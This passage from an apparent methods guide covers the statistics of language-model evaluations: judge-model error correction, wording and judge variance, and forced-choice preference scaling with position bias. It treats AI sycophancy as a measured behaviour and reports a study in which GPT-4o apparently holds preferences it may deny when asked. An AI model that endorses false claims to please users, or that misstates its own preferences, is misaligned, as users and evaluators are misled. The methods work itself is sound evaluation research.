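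Refusals should be counted separately. Suppose that in 1,000 trials with false claims, a model endorses the claim 100 times, corrects it 700 times and declines to discuss it 200 times. It endorses the claim in 10% of all trials, but in 12.5% of the trials where it answers. The first figure is a better guide to how often users get false confirmation, while the second is a better guide to what happens when the model engages with the claim. It is best to report both, because they may rank two models differently if one refuses much more often than the other.

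Whether missing replies matter depends on why they are missing. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, excluded 130 of 12,000 replies because their scoring service timed out. If timeouts have nothing to do with the content, the researcher can leave those trials out or run them again. But a provider's safety filter may block a request and return an error, and long replies are more likely to hit a limit. Dropping such trials may remove the cases the test is meant to measure. To check, the researcher can calculate the rate twice, counting every missing reply first as showing the behaviour and then as not showing it. When 1% of replies are missing, the two results differ by one percentage point. That hardly matters for a behaviour with a rate of 30%, but it is twice the size of a measured rate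 of 0.5%, which makes that figure unreliable.

### Checking a judge model

Free-text replies usually need a judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses. Researchers should compare its scores with human labels before relying on it. Lin recommends first adjusting the judge's instructions using one set of hand-labelled replies, then testing the final version on a second set. Agreement on the first set would overstate how well the judge matches human labels on other replies, because the researcher chose the instructions to fit that set.

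When a behaviour is rare, the overall agreement rate tells us little. If 2% of replies are sycophantic, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with the human labels 98% of the time. Now take a judge that catches 90% of the sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It agrees with the labels on about 97% of replies, yet it gives a rate of 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.7%, more than twice the true one. Researchers therefore need both of the judge's error rates. With them they can correct the measured rate:

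true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 2%. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the rate estimated from the hand-labelled replies had been 4% instead of 3%, the corrected figure would have been 0.9%. The labelled sample therefore has to contain many replies without the behaviour, and they should resemble the replies in the test.

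Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, add an earlier check. They add typing errors or line breaks to a judge's instructions, or replace some words with synonyms, and see whether its ratings stay consistent. A statistical model estimates each reply's underlying quality from the ratings. They then apply two tests. The spread of estimated quality among replies with the same rating should vary by less than 10% between versions of the instructions, and more than 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect real differences instead of estimation error. They compare a judge with human raters only if it passes both. The cut-offs are conventions from other fields, but it makes sense to check consistency first. If a typing error changes a judge's ratings, its agreement with people under one version of the instructions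 may not carry over to another.

A consistent judge can still be wrong, as can a panel of judges that agree. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the quality of teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of expert human raters. Combining the models, either by unanimous vote or by giving more weight to those with better benchmark scores, made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. The human raters had watched videos of the lessons while the models had only transcripts, which may explain some of the gap between them. Averaging several judges removes only the errors that differ between them, so finding the errors they share requires human labels.

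### Treating prompts as a sample

After scoring the replies, the researcher has to estimate how far the average could be from the true rate. Someone who tests sycophancy with one wording of each question usually wants to draw a conclusion about sycophancy in general. Another researcher would have written different questions, phrased them differently and got a somewhat different result, so the error bar should allow for that variation.

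Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating the stimuli in a study as the only ones of interest when the conclusion is about a wider set. Haase and colleagues apply the idea to studies that treat a single reply as typical of a prompt. The same objection applies to treating one wording as typical of all the ways to ask a question.

If a company always deploys a model with the same system prompt, the researcher should hold that prompt fixed, because it is the only one of interest. Wordings also form a sample only if they are versions of the same question. Messing requires them to share the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so he left out the MMLU wording without the letter instruction.

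Suppose a test has *N* items, *V* wordings and *M* judges, and the researcher runs every combination *R* times. A slightly shortened version of Messing's formula for the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M* + σ²(item × wording)/*NV* + σ²(item × judge)/*NM* + σ²(wording × judge)/*VM* + σ²(repeat)/*NVMR*

His full version also has terms for temperature and for more complex interactions. Each σ² is the variance in scores from one source. The item term covers differences between questions, and the wording term covers phrasings that raise or lower the rate across all questions. The item × wording term covers phrasings that raise the rate on some questions and lower it on others. The repeat term covers differences between runs of the same combination. If all the judges score the same reply, adding judges does not average out the randomness in that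 reply, so a researcher should not divide that part of the variance by *M*.

The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Adding items or repeats can't reduce the wording term, because it is divided only by the number of wordings.

In an invented test, a program scores the replies, so the judge terms drop out. The variances are 0.04 for items, 0.002 for wordings, 0.01 for their interaction and 0.10 for repeats. These values would fit a behaviour that occurs in about 19% of replies. The researcher can make at most 1,000 calls to the model.

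| Design | Items | Wordings | Interaction | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 wording, 5 repeats | 0.00020 | 0.00200 | 0.00005 | 0.00010 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 items, 1 wording | 0.00004 | 0.00200 | 0.00001 | 0.00010 | 0.046 |
| 200 items, 5 wordings | 0.00020 | 0.00040 | 0.00001 | 0.00010 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 items, each in one of 5 wordings | 0.00004 | 0.00040 | 0.00001 | 0.00010 | 0.023 |

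Adding 800 questions to the first design barely reduces the standard error, because nearly all of it comes from relying on a single wording. Using five wordings of the original 200 questions cuts the error almost by half. The fourth design reduces it further by spreading the five wordings over 1,000 different questions, much as Yang and colleagues did with the wordings of their pressure tactics. If the researcher already has the questions, this improvement requires no extra calls.

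### Which error bar goes with which claim

The first design also shows how error bars can be too small. If the researcher counts only the variation between repeats, the standard error is 0.010. Treating the 200 questions as a sample raises it to 0.019. The correct value for a claim about the behaviour in general is 0.048, but the researcher cannot detect the difference from data that contain only one wording.

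The first of these suits benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and the second suits generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's overview, the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions would stay the same if someone repeated the test.

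Keller and colleagues also tested 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions.

Mixed models can also separate the variation between questions from an AI model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on which a group of AI models averaged roughly 83%. One task has word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models answered the same question more consistently on the table task, but their scores varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore be more informative on the logic task.

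### Total evaluation error

The NIST report's distinction concerns the choice of questions. Messing extends this reasoning to wordings, judges and temperature, and calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error". His main example uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the industry body that paid his salary for the work. He took 141 replies from four models to 36 of the benchmark's prompts and had three judge models decide whether each reply was safe.

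The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular replies added 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. The judges agreed that most replies were safe. Their disagreement came from the 6% or so of cases where it was unclear whether a refusal was adequate. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary in general, but when Messing removed any one of them, the judge-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance.

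In his safety data and in a second application, where models labelled political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times what a researcher would normally report.

Collecting more data can make a confidence interval less reliable if the interval ignores differences between judges and wordings. Messing took 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies, and had judge models score them. He calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. At 100 comparisons, these intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings about as often as they should. At 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording.

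Averaging across three judges and five wordings also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated replies from 1 to 5. When the judges compared the two replies directly, agreement rose less, from 68.3% to 69.6%. Panels did better here than in Hardy and Kim's study, possibly because models share fewer mistakes about which chatbot reply people will like than about which lessons help children learn.

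When two models face the same questions in the same wordings, a hard question or an awkward phrasing affects both, so most of its effect cancels out of the difference between their scores. A wording still affects the difference to the extent that it suits one model better than the other. Messing measured this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents, by treating the software that runs each agent as a kind of wording. The data covered 17 models under six such programs. The leaderboard's own intervals, which count only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but intervals that also include the variation between tasks and programs separate none.

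### Why studies disagree about wording

Other researchers have found much larger effects of wording than the 0.5% in the safety data. Messing cites two of them. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting alone could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, on models that are now several generations old. Romanou and colleagues (2026) attributed nearly half of the variance in performance to changes in the input that kept its meaning the same. In Haase and colleagues' study, 12 models suggested uses for a plastic bottle, each answering ten prompts 100 times. The prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4.2% of the variance in their number.

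These numbers measure different things. In Messing's safety data, the tested models' replies were already fixed and the wording of the judges' instructions changed, so the result doesn't show how the tested models would have reacted to a reworded question. Haase and colleagues' prompts differed far more than ordinary rewordings do. Four made minor changes such as spelling errors, but others gave an example, told the model to reason step by step or assigned it a highly creative persona. Unsurprisingly, such instructions affected originality but had little effect on the number of ideas, which they did not mention.

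The statistics also differ. Sclar and colleagues' 76 points is the gap between the best and worst formats, which can be large even if most formats give similar results. A share of variance depends on what else varies in the study. Haase and colleagues used a single object, so none of the variance could come from differences between items. The share also depends on whether it refers to single replies or to an average. In the invented example above, wording accounts for 0.002 of the total variance of 0.152 in single replies, or 1.3%. In the average over 1,000 items with one wording, the same 0.002 accounts for 93% of the variance.

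A low percentage in someone else's study is therefore not a good reason to use only one wording. The standard deviation between wordings, in percentage points, is more useful because a researcher can compare it directly with the size of the effect under study. In the example, it was 4.5 percentage points.

Researchers should choose their wordings before they see any results. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues (2025) on research that uses language models to label text. They found that dishonest researchers could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit their purpose. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one that "works" risks a milder version of the same error.

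### Using a pilot to divide the budget

The formula requires variances that are unknown in advance, but a small pilot can provide rough values. The pilot should cross the features that may matter, so that a mixed-effects model, which standard statistical software can fit, can estimate each variance separately. For example, running each of 30 items twice in each of four wordings takes 240 calls. The researcher then puts the estimates into the formula and compares the designs that the remaining budget allows. If a judge model scores the replies, the pilot should include several judges and some human labels.

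Repeats are often a poor use of the main budget. In the formula, the repeat term depends only on the total number of calls, so a call on a new item reduces it as much as a call on an old one, and also reduces the item term. Messing compared strategies on MMLU, where the answer key gives the true accuracy. One design, based on a 30-question pilot, added questions until it had used all 200, then added wordings. Running each question three times in one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that design's. At larger budgets, the pilot-based design had about half the error of a design that asked each question once in one wording, because the single-wording design could not reduce its error further after using all the questions.

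Repeats are worthwhile when new items are slow to make, such as agent tasks that take days to build. They are also needed to find out whether a behaviour occurs occasionally on every prompt or reliably on a few.

Adding judges can be a better use of money. In the safety data, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

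Even an imprecise pilot can help in choosing a design. With the invented variances, the best crossed design for 1,000 calls uses about 143 items in seven wordings and gives a standard error of 0.026. Five wordings gave 0.027, so a moderate mistake in the number of wordings adds little to the standard error.

The reported error bar needs a better estimate of how much wordings vary than a pilot with four wordings can give. Even if the effects are normally distributed and there is no other source of noise, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. The final standard error should therefore come from the main run. If that run has only five wordings and they account for most of the error, a 95% interval needs to extend about 2.8 standard errors either side of the average instead of two. If the behaviour never appears in the pilot, the estimated variances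 are all zero and can't guide the design. The researcher then needs the bounds for very rare events described in the section on predicting deployed behaviour.

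## Forced-choice tests: design and analysis

On a forced-choice trial, the model must pick one of the options given. Researchers often measure preferences this way because models tend to avoid the question when they can reply freely. A model asked to choose between funding a hospital and funding a school, for example, may discuss the merits of each without choosing. Limiting the answer to "A" or "B" prevents this, and a program can then score the reply without a judge model.

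A model asked for ratings may give nearly everything a 7 or an 8 out of 10. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) cites an earlier study by DiGiuseppe and Flynn in which language models placed open-ended survey answers on a scale. Different models agreed more closely when they compared the answers in pairs than when they rated each one from 0 to 10, but comparing pairs takes about 20 times as many calls. A forced choice also makes the model answer when it has no preference, and those answers look the same as any others.

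### Designing the comparisons

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models with forced choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt presented two of them as Option A and Option B, asked which the model would prefer and told it to reply with only the letter.

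**Pairs.** With 500 descriptions there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each one ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million calls, so researchers test only some of them. The chosen pairs must link every description to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, or the descriptions can't all be placed on one scale. Close pairs are the most informative, because a pair where the model always picks the same description shows only that the gap is large. Mazeika and colleagues used earlier answers to choose the next pairs, a method related to the adaptive tests described later.

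Each pair of options should appear equally often in both orders. In Mazeika and colleagues' template, the first option is always "A", so a model that favours the first position and one that favours the letter A would produce identical data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) replaced A and B with randomly drawn letters. Mazeika and colleagues tried other labels, such as Red and Blue, but kept each label tied to a position. GPT-4o's fitted preferences hardly changed.

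**Wording.** Chawla and colleagues used four versions of each instruction: two phrasings, each with and without an assigned role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. Mazeika and colleagues tried other phrasings, typing errors and seven languages, and placed the question after a long software-engineering task. The fitted preferences again correlated strongly across these changes.

**Repeats.** Mazeika and colleagues usually ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0. At a 50% choice rate, ten trials give a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the estimate for any single pair is imprecise. The fitted scale is more precise because each option appears in many pairs.

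Offering a "no preference" option lets the model report a tie, but the model may also pick it instead of making a hard choice. A sensible compromise is to force every choice in the main run and repeat a sample of pairs with the extra option. The option also affects comparisons between models and people. When Chawla and colleagues had people compare jokes, the raters could answer that neither was funnier, and the researchers dropped those answers. The models had to choose every time, so their data include the close calls that the human data leave out.

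### From choices to a scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score *s* and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one option beats the other:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

The same formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its not happening:

log-odds(A over B) = *s*_A − *s*_B

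When two options have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. It picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time when the gap between scores is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If one option wins every comparison, its score has no finite best value, so researchers often add a mild assumption that extreme scores are unlikely.

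The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, starts from a different picture. On each trial, every option's value is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the model picks the option with the higher draw. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) ÷ √(*σ*²_A + *σ*²_B))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When all the variances are equal, the two models make very similar predictions. Mazeika and colleagues let each option have its own variance, so the model could be more erratic about some options than others.

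Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A difference measures how consistently the model picks one option over another, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. Someone who always takes $101 over $100 produces a very large difference in scores, even though the options differ by only one dollar.

The size of the gap between two options also depends on the temperature. If the model replies with a single letter and no reasoning, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a 73% preference becomes an 88% one. Mazeika and colleagues found that scores fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, but multiplying every score by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. It is therefore safer to compare rankings than gaps across studies run at different temperatures.

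Some of Mazeika and colleagues' most striking claims depend on gaps. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. To get this figure, they asked about different numbers of lives in each country and fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the scores, where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*. A difference of 2.3*a* gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 1.6*a* gives five to one. A modest error in the gap can therefore double or halve the exchange rate.

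### Correcting for order

To allow for a position effect, researchers add a term *b* to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds(A over B) = *s*_A − *s*_B + *b* when A comes first, and *s*_A − *s*_B − *b* when A comes second

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit this version to models that act as judges, with a separate *b* for each judge. A positive *b* means the judge favours the first option.

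If a model chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second, the log-odds of choosing A are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum is the preference for A, 0.90, and half their difference is the order effect, 1.30. With no order effect, a preference of 0.90 corresponds to choosing A 71% of the time.

The plain average of 90% and 40% is 65%, which is lower than 71% because probabilities have less room to move near 100%. The order effect raises 71% by 19 points in one order and lowers it by 31 in the other, so averaging pulls the result towards 50%.

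Cai and colleagues point out that averaged choices generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. The misfit is slight in this example but grows with the order effect. If *b* is 3 and two options are one unit apart, the higher-scoring option is chosen 55% of the time, averaged over both orders. Bradley–Terry scores based on that 55% would predict 69% for options four times as far apart, but the actual average is 87%.

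An analyst can sometimes estimate the order effect even when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose an AI model sees A before B, B before C and C before A, and chooses the first option 73% of the time in each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score differences around this loop must sum to zero, so the fit attributes the whole pattern to order, with *b* = 1 and three equal scores. But an AI model whose preferences really were circular would give the same data. Showing each pair in both orders distinguishes the two explanations.

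### Do position effects mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position effects are a way for a model to express indifference in a forced choice. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. On this reading, the model is roughly indifferent between $3,000 and the car.

Their statistical evidence is that the fitted scale predicts held-out choices much better when they average the two orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50. Three invented models show why this evidence is inconclusive.

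| Invented model | Chooses X when X comes first | Chooses X when X comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers X, with a strong order effect | 99.8% | 1.8% | 50.8% |

The third model has a preference of 1 and an order effect of 5, so without the order effect it would choose X 73% of the time. Averaging almost erases that preference. Averaging would still improve the fit for all the other pairs, because it removes an influence unrelated to the options. This would be true whether the order effect reflected indifference, came from a habit or overrode a mild preference.

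The car example has the same weakness. A constant bias towards the first option would decide the choice whenever the model valued the two options about equally, but not when it strongly preferred one. GPT-4o showed this pattern, so it might prefer the car to $3,000, but not by enough to overcome the bias.

A better test would raise the amount in small steps and record the probability of each answer in each order. If the push is constant, the log-odds of choosing the money should rise steadily in both orders. If the model uses "A" to signal a tie, the log-odds should stay flat across a range of amounts and then change sharply. Offering a "no preference" option would give further evidence, since an indifferent model should often choose it.

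In older models, position effects were too large to explain as occasional tie-breaking. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a study by Laurito and colleagues in which models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, they chose the first option from 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the run.

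Żatuchin counts an item as decided by position if the model chose the same position in both orders. The share of such items ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, with a median of 0.40. A model choosing at random would also pick the same position twice for about half the items, so chance alone could produce a share of 0.40, but not a share of 0.84 or the extreme rates of choosing the first option.

The position effects in this study could also look like a preference. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than those by other models. Position determined 72% of its choices about its own descriptions, compared with 26% for the others, which moved the score for its own descriptions closer to 50%. Among the items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points. Dropping the other items is a crude correction, because it also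 removes most of the close comparisons. Żatuchin recommends recording the position on every trial and including it in the statistical model.

Denney and DiGiuseppe found smaller effects in JEV, a commercial system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When they repeated 493 identical comparisons of survey answers, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set and 8.5% in another. Repeating the trials in only one order would therefore have made the choices look more stable than they were.

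Reversing the order of the two answers changed JEV's choice in 37% of the pairs about which it was least confident, and in none of the pairs where it had given its choice a probability above 95%. Scales built from each order alone correlated at 0.982, so the order had little effect on the overall ranking. These results may not carry over to models that generate text. JEV leaned towards the second answer in one set of pairs and had almost no lean in the other, so order bias can depend on the question, and a correction estimated on one question may be wrong for another.

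When there are more than two options, researchers can test whether some positions win more often than others. Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers written to reflect different cultures. They balanced the order of the answers with a Latin square. To measure the position effect, they compared the number of choices in each position with the number expected if all ten were equally popular. This gives a chi-square statistic, which they converted to Cramér's *V*:

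*V* = √(χ² ÷ (*N*(*k* − 1)))

for *N* choices among *k* positions. They report negligible order effects, which by their convention means a *V* below 0.10. That limit is fairly generous with ten options. One position could win almost 19% of the time instead of 10%, with the rest sharing the loss equally, and *V* would still be under 0.10. The Latin square protects the main result anyway, since a favoured position helps every culture equally. The models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time on average, twice the rate expected by chance.

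### One scale or several?

Correcting for order does not remove the assumption that the model has one underlying ranking, plus some random noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open-weight models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, US cities by population and radioactive isotopes by half-life. The second set comes from the Moral Machine, a large online study of human judgements about self-driving cars.

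Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. They compared violations in the real choices with those in choices simulated from a single ranking with noise. The real choices broke the condition more, even within a single wording and order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

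The typical excess over the simulations was small. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model's choices about cities to about 9 points for another model's choices about whom to sacrifice. Two features of the test also limit what it rules out.

Strong transitivity assumes that the options are equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model does not. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 15 for A and 1 for the others. The Thurstone formula then gives 60% for A over B, 76% for B over C and 69% for A over C. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as the other two, so this example violates it even though the means give a single ranking. An actual cycle, such as the one with the athlete, would still contradict the Thurstone model if the choices were reliable.

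The other possible confound is the labels. In the published procedure, each pair of items is randomly assigned two letters, which stay the same for all its trials. A bias toward one letter would then push every choice about that pair the same way, which could look like an inconsistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with wording and order held fixed, but not with labels held fixed.

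To see whether several rankings would explain the choices better, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales:

P(A over B) = Σ *π*_k [*α*_k/2 + (1 − *α*_k) × BT_k(A over B)]

On each trial, the model uses ranking *k* with probability *π*_k. It then chooses by coin toss with probability *α*_k and otherwise follows that ranking's Bradley–Terry probabilities, BT_k. The effective number of rankings summarises the result. It is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

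| Items | Effective number of rankings, lowest to highest model | Improvement in predicting held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People in the path of a car | 1.00 to 4.89 | Among the largest |
| Isotopes | 1.00 to 4.48 | Among the largest |
| Jokes | 1.00 to 3.49 | Small or absent |
| Cities | 1.00 to 4.86 | Small or absent |

For the last column, Chawla and colleagues removed every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the scales to the rest and predicted the missing choices. They repeated this for each other fifth and compared the results with those from one ordinary Bradley–Terry scale. These predictions are better evidence than the transitivity test, since a quirk of one pair's letters wouldn't help to predict another pair. They also show that a high number of rankings is not enough by itself, because the extra rankings barely improved the predictions for the jokes and the cities,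 even though most models needed more than one ranking for each.

The number of rankings and the transitivity test can also conflict. Gemma 4 31B's choices needed only one ranking each for people, isotopes and cities, but failed the test on all three. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain those failures.

A second ranking also doesn't have to represent a second set of values. When ranking the 50 cities by population, which has a correct answer, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They interpret the moral rankings as different systems of value, but acknowledge that they have not checked the rankings independently and that correlated noise could look similar.

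These results seem to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the largest models' preferences formed cycles less than 1% of the time. Part of the explanation is that a cycle is a much worse failure than a violation of strong transitivity. When JEV chose between every pair of 80 survey answers, its choices formed a cycle in under 1% of all sets of three, so its ranking was nearly consistent. The gaps between its scores were less consistent, and its choices met strong transitivity only 80% of the time.

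A single scale may therefore rank options well enough but misrepresent the distances between them, and the exchange rates between lives depend on those distances. How far this applies to leading models is unknown, because Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small ones and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increased with size. A researcher who reports one scale should at least show how well it predicts held-out pairs and whether a second ranking does better. Even a scale that passes these checks may not predict what the model does outside the test, which the next section covers.

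### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, a method from psychophysics, separates the ability to tell things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. If every claim in a test is false, like the user's claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that can't recognise falsehoods gets the same score as one that says yes to everything. The researcher therefore needs to include true claims as well. They can then calculate the hit rate *H*, which is the share of true claims the model endorses, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of false claims it endorses.

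Sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. A *d*′ of 0 means the model cannot tell true claims from false ones. A negative *c* means the model is biased towards answering yes.

| Invented model | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
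|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Agreeable | 98% | 85% | 56.5% | 1.02 | −1.55 |

With equal numbers of true and false claims, the balanced model is more accurate by 12.5 percentage points, yet the two models are almost equally good at telling true claims from false ones. The agreeable model endorses so many false claims because it answers yes too readily. Teaching it more facts would probably improve its accuracy less than making it agree less readily.

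Forcing a choice is another way to deal with a lean towards yes. The researcher shows a true claim and a false one together and asks which is true, so "yes" is no longer an answer. A lean towards one position can still affect the result, but the same method handles it. Suppose the model picks the true claim 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, as in the earlier example. It then picks the first option in 90% of trials when that option is true and in 60% when it is false. For a choice between two options, the formula for sensitivity is

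*d*′ = [*z*(0.90) − *z*(0.60)] ÷ √2 = 0.73

Without the position effect, the model would answer correctly Φ(*d*′/√2) = 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry correction gave 71% because it uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

If either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite, so researchers usually add half a trial to each count before calculating it. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for true and false claims. To check this, researchers can tell the model to say yes only when it is sure, then run the test again. The instruction should change *c* and leave *d*′ about the same. If *d*′ changes a lot, either the assumption is wrong or the instruction has altered how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones.

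## Do forced choices predict what a model does when free to answer?

Researchers usually run forced-choice tests to learn how a model will behave in other situations. If GPT-4o favours one country's citizens when it picks between two options, researchers may worry that it would also favour them when drafting a plan for distributing aid, but they need separate evidence for this.

Researchers can check whether the model takes the same position when the format changes, for example when it writes a paragraph instead of choosing a lettered option. They can also check whether the test result predicts other behaviour, which psychologists call predictive validity. The result should be stable over time too, since people may use a model for months after the test.

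### The Political Compass Test without the force

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) were the first to state the problem clearly, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

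Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that had given this test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four options, and only three tested whether changing the prompt or the order of the propositions changed the results.

They then gave the propositions and options to ten models without telling them to choose. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the model that did so most often, an early version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 75.8% of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only six. Most of these models, then, took a side only when told to choose.

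The kind of pressure also affected whether models complied. Röttger and colleagues tried four instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 almost never complied with any of them. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass throughout, but asking it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition shifted its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions.

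Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked two models to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed in writing with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice test, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues report that most of these changes were towards the right and towards libertarianism. But a tendency to choose "agree" in the multiple-choice format could produce the same pattern. If that tendency disappears when the model writes an essay, its apparent politics will shift in a direction that depends on how the propositions are worded. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have written without that instruction.

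Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, such as "this model disagrees with this proposition when asked for a blog post", over global ones, such as "this model is left-wing". They also thought later models might be more stable. This seems right within a single format, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently, but that doesn't show that larger models' choices carry over to other formats any better.

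### Making the model do what it chose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are what they choose when the choice has real consequences for them. Most forced-choice tests of models measure stated preferences, because the model never receives the option it picks.

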